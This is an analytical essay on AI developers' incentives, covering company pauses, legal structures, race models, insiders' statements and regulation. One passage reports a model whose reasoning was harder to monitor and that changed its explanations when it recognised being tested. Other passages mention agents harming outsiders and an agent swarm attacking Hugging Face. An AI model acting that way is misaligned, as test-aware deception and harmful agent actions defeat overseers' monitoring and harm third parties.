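OpenAI's announcement was mostly about the future. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue that society must limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, they want developers to have safeguards ready before their systems cross each of a series of thresholds. Altman and Brockman also say that the September pause hurt OpenAI competitively.

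Altman and Brockman give no figure for any threshold, no date and no enforcement body, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on Tech Trenches, a software developer's blog. Until OpenAI names a threshold, nobody can tell whether it has crossed one. The September pause is therefore better evidence of the company's intentions than the November statement, because OpenAI stopped doing something.

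### Commitment, prudence and publicity

A company may pause because it cares about the public, but it may also want to protect itself from a disaster, look responsible, or avoid lawsuits. The same pause can serve all these purposes, so we have to ask whether the company would have paused even if it didn't care about the public.

A company that cared only about itself would still take some precautions. It would weigh the cost of a precaution against the losses it might prevent, as an emergency room does when it tests for heart attacks, but it would count only its own losses.

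Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If its next model would raise revenue by 10 per cent, a six-week delay would cost about $0.8 billion. If a disaster would wipe out a company worth $1.5 trillion, the delay would pay for itself by lowering the chance of disaster by more than about 1 in 1,900. A thief who copied the model could do enormous damage to Anthropic, so a selfish company might well choose to delay.

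But if the delay let a rival take the lead and cost Anthropic 5 per cent of its value, the delay would have to lower the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points to be worthwhile. Few people would call such a delay simple prudence. So we can't tell whether Anthropic acted out of prudence or commitment without knowing what it expected to lose, and the people who know that want credit for the decision.

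The blogger at Tech Trenches stresses that outsiders can't verify the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. Anthropic also released its most profitable kinds of product on schedule, including new versions of two models ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, which would be a gain of roughly $100 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. However, index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway and may account for much of the rise.

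However, one of the blogger's facts seems to count in Anthropic's favour. The company had already disclosed in its October filing that it had delayed training a new model by more than a month, and listed this among the risks to investors. A false statement there could have led to lawsuits, and an alarming one could have lowered the share price. A company that wanted only praise would have had little reason to mention the delay first in a list of risks.

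Fear of liability is a more plausible explanation for what happened in August and September. OpenAI's agents had harmed outsiders, and on 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Any company in that position has reason to stop whatever caused the harm. But OpenAI paused most work on its most capable models, which went well beyond correcting the test that failed.

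A company's private lobbying can also reveal its intentions. In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been promoting a draft bill to members of Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have overridden state rules on subjects such as incident reporting, possibly including parts of the California law that Anthropic had endorsed. After the report appeared, a member of Anthropic's policy staff said the company would revise that part. In November, Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes this position in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but finds that Anthropic only sometimes makes short-term sacrifices to do the right thing.

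Independent observers inside a company could provide much better evidence. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's. They could confirm when training began and whether anyone used a new model for forbidden research during the 14 days. But according to Tech Trenches, he does not say that anyone checks the 14 days. When METR spent several weeks inside Anthropic in 2026, the company removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

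Even sincere restraint may be too small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers Anthropic's steps a move in the right direction, but his group, the AI Futures Project, thinks developers would need many years of slower progress to make the risk very small. Six weeks of restraint hardly matters by that standard, whatever Anthropic's motives were, though it may seem unnecessary to someone who thinks present systems pose little danger.

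### Whether legal form predicts conduct

If these legal structures work, companies that have them should behave differently from companies that don't. Lévesque (2026), who teaches law at Queen's University in Canada, investigates this in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute that compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. She describes each company's structure, examines how the company has behaved, and considers what could enforce its mission. She also compares structures over time at OpenAI, which has been a nonprofit, a capped-profit company and a public benefit corporation.

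She concludes that all three companies "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve any tension in favour of financial interest. She attributes this to the cost of AI, which forces developers to keep raising money to train and run their models, regardless of their charters. Anthropic, for example, has promised to pay roughly $500 billion for computing according to the Los Angeles Times, or $800 billion according to Mowshowitz, and it owes much of that whether or not it uses the computers. It would struggle to make those payments if it stopped improving its products for long.

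The comparison over time is the most informative part of the method, because it follows one company through three legal forms. But OpenAI also became much larger over those years, faced more competition and built more dangerous systems, so we can't attribute every change in its behaviour to its structure. Comparing the three companies is even harder. Founders who already worry about AI are more likely to choose an unusual structure, so good behaviour at such a company might come entirely from the founders.

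Lévesque's conclusion also seems too strong if it covers every tension. OpenAI shelved a finished model and paused most work on its best ones, and Anthropic kept Mythos from the public for about four months. Amodei wrote on X that this had probably lost the company a significant part of its lead. Lévesque could reply that careful behaviour protects a developer's reputation and so serves its long-term financial interest. That may be true, but if every pause that sets a company back counts as serving its financial interest, it is hard to see what a company could do that would count against her conclusion.

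The weaker claim, that a developer's legal form is a poor predictor of its behavior, has more support. All three companies have withdrawn a commitment. Companies with ordinary structures have also shown restraint. In September 2026 Google limited early access to its Gemini 4 Argon model, and Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Four companies are too few for a statistical test, but there is no obvious difference between those with special structures and those without.

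Legal form mattered in 2025, when the attorneys general had a say in OpenAI's restructuring only because a nonprofit controlled the company. They had no comparable power to tell Google's directors to ignore shareholders on safety. Anthropic's investors can't vote to make it train models faster, whereas investors in most companies can replace directors who refuse such a demand. So a legal form can give someone the power to stop a company, or protect managers who want to stop, but those people still have to choose to act.

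We would learn more if one of these bodies used its power against the managers' wishes. For example, if the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit had ordered the company to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, that would be good evidence that the conditions of 2025 work. If Altman made the decision himself, it is evidence about him, and a different chief executive might have released the model.

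## Competition between AI companies and the role of government

The leading AI developers have different charters, but they all compete with one another, which may be why we can infer so little about a developer's conduct from its charter. Even managers who want to serve the public may take risks they dislike if they expect a less careful company to overtake them.

### A race between two companies

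Suppose two companies, A and B, are developing powerful AI. Each can be careful or fast. A careful company tests its systems thoroughly and delays a release when something looks wrong, while a fast one skips much of this. The payoffs below are made up and could stand for profit or, in a company with higher motives, influence over how AI turns out.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3 each | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
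| **A is fast** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | 2 each |

If company B is careful, company A gets 4 points by being fast and 3 by being careful. If B is fast, A gets 2 by being fast and 1 by being careful. Being fast is therefore always better for A by one point, and the same is true for B. Both end up fast with 2 points each, although they could have had 3 each by both being careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The companies can't solve this problem just by promising to be careful, because each would gain by breaking the promise.

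So far, speed has endangered nobody. Now suppose that each fast company adds a chance *p* of a catastrophe that would cost every company *C*. A company still gains one point by being fast, but it also expects to lose *p* × *C*. Care becomes the better choice exactly when

> *p* × *C* > 1

If *C* is 20, a company should be careful when *p* is above 5 per cent. If *p* is only 2 per cent, a fast company loses 0.4 points on average from the risk it creates, which is less than it gains, so both companies still race. Each also loses 0.4 points from the risk its rival creates, so they end up with 1.2 each instead of 3. The public may do much worse. If everyone else would lose 10,000 points in the catastrophe, each fast company adds 200 points of expected harm to outsiders and ignores all of it when deciding.

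A company may therefore race because it thinks the risk is small, or because it expects to bear little of the loss, since its own loss, *C*, stops growing once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt it. Companies may also disagree about the probability of disaster, *p*. If A puts it at 10 per cent and B at 2 per cent, A will move more cautiously than B. A then falls behind but still faces the risk that B creates, so the least worried company determines how fast development proceeds.

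A company that worries about AI risk but races anyway usually says that somebody less responsible would otherwise win. That defence fails in this game because company A's speed adds to the danger without reducing the danger from company B. To work, the defence also has to assume that A could prevent B's mistakes by winning.

### What the published models assume

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman make this assumption in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and only the winner's precautions matter. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

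A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But it would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The teams stop cutting when the gain and the loss balance, which happens at

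> *s* = µ ÷ (*e* × *n*)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With µ = 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

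Less enmity between teams makes the race safer, and in these examples more teams make it more dangerous. Less obviously, it also becomes more dangerous when teams know their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak will rarely win unless it takes risks, so it has little to lose by cutting safety. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind will cut safety to stay in front. Outside inspectors of AI companies could avoid spreading this knowledge by reporting only on precautions.

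In this model, teams take enormous risks even though a disaster would wipe out everything they could have won. Making companies pay for all the harm they cause might therefore not be enough to stop a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. But the model has no customers, courts or governments, and it assumes the race has a finishing line.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written at OpenAI, describes a more ordinary market, in which the race may have no end point and companies simply try to stay ahead. Buyers prefer safe products, and companies may face lawsuits and regulation. Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit. They don't believe this, but use the assumption to examine a bad case. They also warn that treating companies this way may help make it true.

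Their argument holds only if being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They acknowledge that it may not, because a later company can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If being second is nearly as profitable, companies have little reason to skip a test.

They also argue that drug companies, which profit from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers have made unsafe drugs expensive to sell. AI is different because buyers can't easily judge a system's safety, many of the victims may be third parties, and even the developer may not understand the product.

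Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation easier. Four of them correspond to changes in the numbers in our game: both companies get more than 3 when both are careful, a careful company gets more than 1 when its rival cheats, the cheat gets less than 4, or both get less than 2 when they race. The fifth is trust, which matters only once some of these numbers have changed.

Suppose customers will pay extra for AI from an industry they trust, so that two careful companies get 5 each. A company that expects its rival to be careful should now be careful too, since it would get only 4 by being fast. If it expects its rival to be fast, it should still be fast. It does better by being careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to be careful. If inspectors caught cheats early enough that a careful company with a fast rival got 1.5 instead of 1, that threshold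 would fall to one in three.

Repeated dealings can also build trust between companies, because a company that cheats may face punishment later. If AI advances in a sudden leap, there may be no later opportunity to punish cheating.

### What people in the industry say

Jacob Coxon, who trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, gave a first-hand account of such a race when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He said that OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes. He believed Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would be as responsible (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

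The defence of racing to win at AI works only if the winner can prevent other companies' mistakes. Coxon called it a "hubristic gamble", according to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*. He was optimistic that American developers could agree to slow down after the attack on Hugging Face, but he thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

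Two of his colleagues supported parts of his account. Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that studies how to oversee AI, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building it because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Evan Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

Many more employees had already described the pressure in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatories at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more than 1,300 by September. The signatories wrote that every company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together,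 but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. A rough count on the evening it appeared found that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google. Many who did not sign may have agreed with the letter or never heard of it. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the wording was much too mild. He thought that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, somebody would close it immediately.

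The letter is good evidence that many insiders believe they are in something like a prisoner's dilemma, but weaker evidence that they are right, because blaming rivals is also a convenient excuse for doing what they already wanted to do. Sharma and Monalisa, two Indian researchers writing about Coxon's resignation, observe that each company can think itself responsible while the race as a whole is irresponsible.

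*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. They have to earn that back, and a company that sells shares at a very high price needs to keep improving its models to justify that price. This makes the pressure plausible. However, we can't infer from the size of the investment how much a company would gain by skipping a particular test, which is what matters in the game.

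Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have also denied that care and speed conflict much. Nolan reports that they claim more powerful models usually follow users' intentions better, although the consequences can be worse when they don't. If customers want obedient AI, competition may reward some kinds of safety work. On one of OpenAI's internal tests, misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4 per cent with GPT-6 Astra, according to Tom's Hardware. But Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor, and the model sometimes changed its explanations when it recognised that it was being tested. Customers notice when a model ignores their instructions, but they can't easily detect these problems, so they are unlikely to pay a company to correct them.

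### Amodei's plan and Zuckerberg's doubts

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) blames part of the danger on a race to the bottom between companies. In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about how dangerous AI might behave. By September 2026 he thought taking an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

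Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each developer would admit embedded evaluators, as some banks admit supervisors who work alongside their staff. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on how fast AI advances. Third, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic took the first step alone, but the second requires rivals to cooperate. Amodei says some forms of cooperation would be legally difficult without the government's support.

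He also hopes for a "race to the top". When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once several candidates have told them. In the game, a careful company gains extra points by attracting better staff. This would change a company's choice only if the better staff were worth more than the lead it gave up.

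Amodei admits that this influence is greatest when Anthropic leads the field, and that its lead also makes the field move faster. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is then encouraging its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He thinks the better practices don't justify the faster race if even the best of them are still inadequate.

Altman and Musk both supported Amodei, but Musk's agreement committed him to little. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that his reply, "Dario is right", mentioned no policy. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them could reduce misuse, but a company could still use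 the withheld model to build its successor.

ETV Bharat reported in September 2026 that Mark Zuckerberg had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, citing Meta's own delay of its Muse model. If a company will delay a model without any agreement, caution must sometimes be in its interest already. But one such delay doesn't show what the company would do if a rival were about to overtake it. Amodei's plan also needs Meta to take part, because a company that didn't slow down could gain customers from those that did.

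### How a government could change the payoffs

A government can make being fast less attractive by punishing it. If it catches a careless company with probability *q* and fines it *F*, care becomes the better choice when

> *p* × *C* + *q* × *F* > 1

Suppose *p* × *C* is 0.4, as before. If the government catches half of the careless companies, any fine above 1.2 points is enough to deter carelessness. If it catches only one in ten, the fine must be above 6 points. Inspectors who work inside a company can therefore have the same effect as a much larger fine. With a rule like this, both companies would be careful and get 3 points each, so even selfish companies have a reason to ask for it.

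Regulation must cover every relevant company and penalize the conduct that makes AI dangerous. Askell and colleagues warn that a regulator who can't tell how risky a system is may be too strict or too lenient, and that a company may move to a country with looser rules. Badly designed rules can even increase the danger, for example by rewarding companies for passing a test that has little to do with how their systems behave in use.

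Some people in the industry have asked for binding rules. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, favours both voluntary restraint and rules that would slow every company. In his November essay, Amodei proposed a federal law that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of frontier AI development as a whole. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the law.

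President Trump and others think that civil or criminal liability gives companies enough reason to make their products safe. That may be true of a faulty product that injures a few customers, but the argument is much less convincing for a disaster that would bankrupt the company or leave no courts to hold it liable.

### When rules serve the companies they restrain

Regulatory capture happens when a government body that is supposed to protect the public instead serves the industry it regulates. This can happen without bribery, because officials may rely on companies for information or hope to work for them later, while the public takes little notice.

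A captured regulator might leave an industry alone, or it might impose rules that the largest companies can afford and their smaller rivals can't. Suppose every developer had to buy a $5 million audit. At its revenue rate in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would have covered the cost in about 80 minutes, whereas a start-up with $20 million in revenue would have to spend a quarter of it.

AI companies' support for a rule may be a sign of regulatory capture, but companies stuck in a race would also want a rule that made all of them careful. To tell which explanation applies, we can ask whether the rule restrains the companies that support it, whether an outsider can enforce it, and whether it burdens small rivals that pose little danger.

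#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do, have an internal team check its controls, hire an independent auditor, and appoint a board committee to oversee the other three layers.

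The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States, compares it with the agreements his team used to negotiate, which had to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the accord, the companies "believe" that each of them "should" act. They use the firmer word "will" only when they promise to meet regularly to set standards.

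The White House's AI safety accord has no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. Critics quoted in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* point out that it leaves terms such as "alignment" undefined and never mentions slowing down. Wheeler (2026) argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies can still decide how much oversight they will have.

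In our game, the accord sets no fine for companies that break it. It could still build trust if auditors told rivals or the public which companies were complying, but it doesn't require auditors to disclose this.

AI Central considers the accord a case of regulatory capture. The companies already had most of the controls in the accord, which suggests that it may make sense to turn them into law later. If that happened, the companies would have helped write rules they already met, while newcomers would have to pay to catch up. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has also described the companies' safety campaign as an attempt to shut out competitors.

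The evidence fits at least as well with another explanation, that the government may have wanted weak rules whatever the companies said. Trump had already refused to slow AI down, and AI Central itself says the accord asks for less than any of the companies had publicly demanded. The accord also places no burden on newcomers for now. It fails to restrain its signatories, but whether it will protect them from competition depends on a law that has not been written.

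Meanwhile, the FTC was investigating several of the same companies. It planned to demand documents and compel executives to testify, which is evidence that the industry had not captured the whole government.

#### California, Illinois and the European Union

California's SB 53 fits the capture theory poorly in one respect, because its heavier duties don't apply to most start-ups. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold would spend only 1 per cent of its revenue on our hypothetical $5 million audit. Anthropic endorsed the law, and AI Central reports that OpenAI dropped its opposition to California's safety bills in September 2026.

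SB 53 is better at informing the public than at restraining a company determined to move fast. It lets each developer write the safety policy it has to follow, and its maximum penalty of $1 million does little to change companies' incentives, though a company might lose customers or staff if it were publicly found to have broken its own policy.

Illinois has an audit law, which could reveal more than a company's own account, since an auditor may find things the company would leave out. Capture is also a danger here if the company chooses and pays the auditor, because an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own securities. New York's RAISE Act, another law on frontier developers, takes effect in January 2027.

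The European Union can impose penalties large enough to matter to large AI companies. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and order changes. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine these developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $30 billion, the maximum fine would be $900 million, 900 times California's maximum for one violation.

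These powers began after the attack on Hugging Face and were only four months old in early December 2026, so they have had little time to change how anyone builds AI. American technology companies have opposed the Act, so it is not an obvious case of regulatory capture by them. Tom's Hardware mentions the complaint that the Act delays new products for the EU's 450 million people.

The United States has no comparable federal law. The White House (2026) proposed a national policy framework for AI, but it had not been enacted as of July, when the research database AGORA copied it. A 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI would not have replaced state rules with federal ones. At the other extreme, Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would pause advanced AI. At the end of November 2026, Amodei was still outlining what a federal law on frontier AI might contain.

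### The case against holding companies back

Governments have their own incentives, so a rule that slows AI may not serve the public interest either. A regulator who approves a dangerous system will be blamed for it, but one who delays a useful system is less likely to be blamed, because the people who would have benefited may never find out. Regulators therefore have a reason to be more cautious than the public would want.

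Delaying advanced AI could mean losing very large benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could eventually prevent one death in ten, each year of delay would result in about 6 million more deaths.

This is a serious loss, but a slowdown could still be worth it. With about 8 billion people alive, a one-year delay would save more lives on average than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 1,300. This comparison probably understates the case for slowing down, because doctors and scientists could keep using existing models in the meantime. It overstates the case if companies would waste the year, or if a less careful developer would use it to catch up.

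Rules could also create the "safety cartel" that Max von Thun fears. He thinks competition rules and rules that make it easy for customers to switch between AI systems could help. A government could also exempt small developers, as California does. But openly available models complicate such an exemption, because a small developer could publish a powerful model that anyone could alter. Tom's Hardware reports that people have already removed the safeguards from some openly available models.

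The most common objection to slowing down concerns China. Trump wrote that "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", and Amodei also insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The two countries are in much the same position as the companies in our game, except that no government above them can fine whichever one moves fast. If only the United States slowed down, China might end up setting the pace.

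How long the United States could wait depends on its lead. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks China is too far behind for Amodei's proposal to threaten the West's position, and Mowshowitz also thinks America is in a position to take reasonable precautions. But Mozilla estimates that the lead over the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, is only about four months. If that is right, the lead would cover a six-week delay but not the year or two that Amodei wants, unless the followers also slowed down.

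They might slow down somewhat without meaning to, since some of them learn by copying the leaders' models. Amodei wants to make copying harder and to stop China from buying advanced chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures would lengthen America's lead, but they may also make China less willing to cooperate. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to exclude China through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

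In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, enmity makes a race more dangerous, so a policy that lengthens one side's lead may also make the other side take more risks. The two governments took a small step toward building trust in September 2026, when they agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help them respond to an accident, but it does not require either country to slow down. To do that, each would need a way to check that the other had slowed down too. The employees who signed the July letter had asked their government to help develop one.
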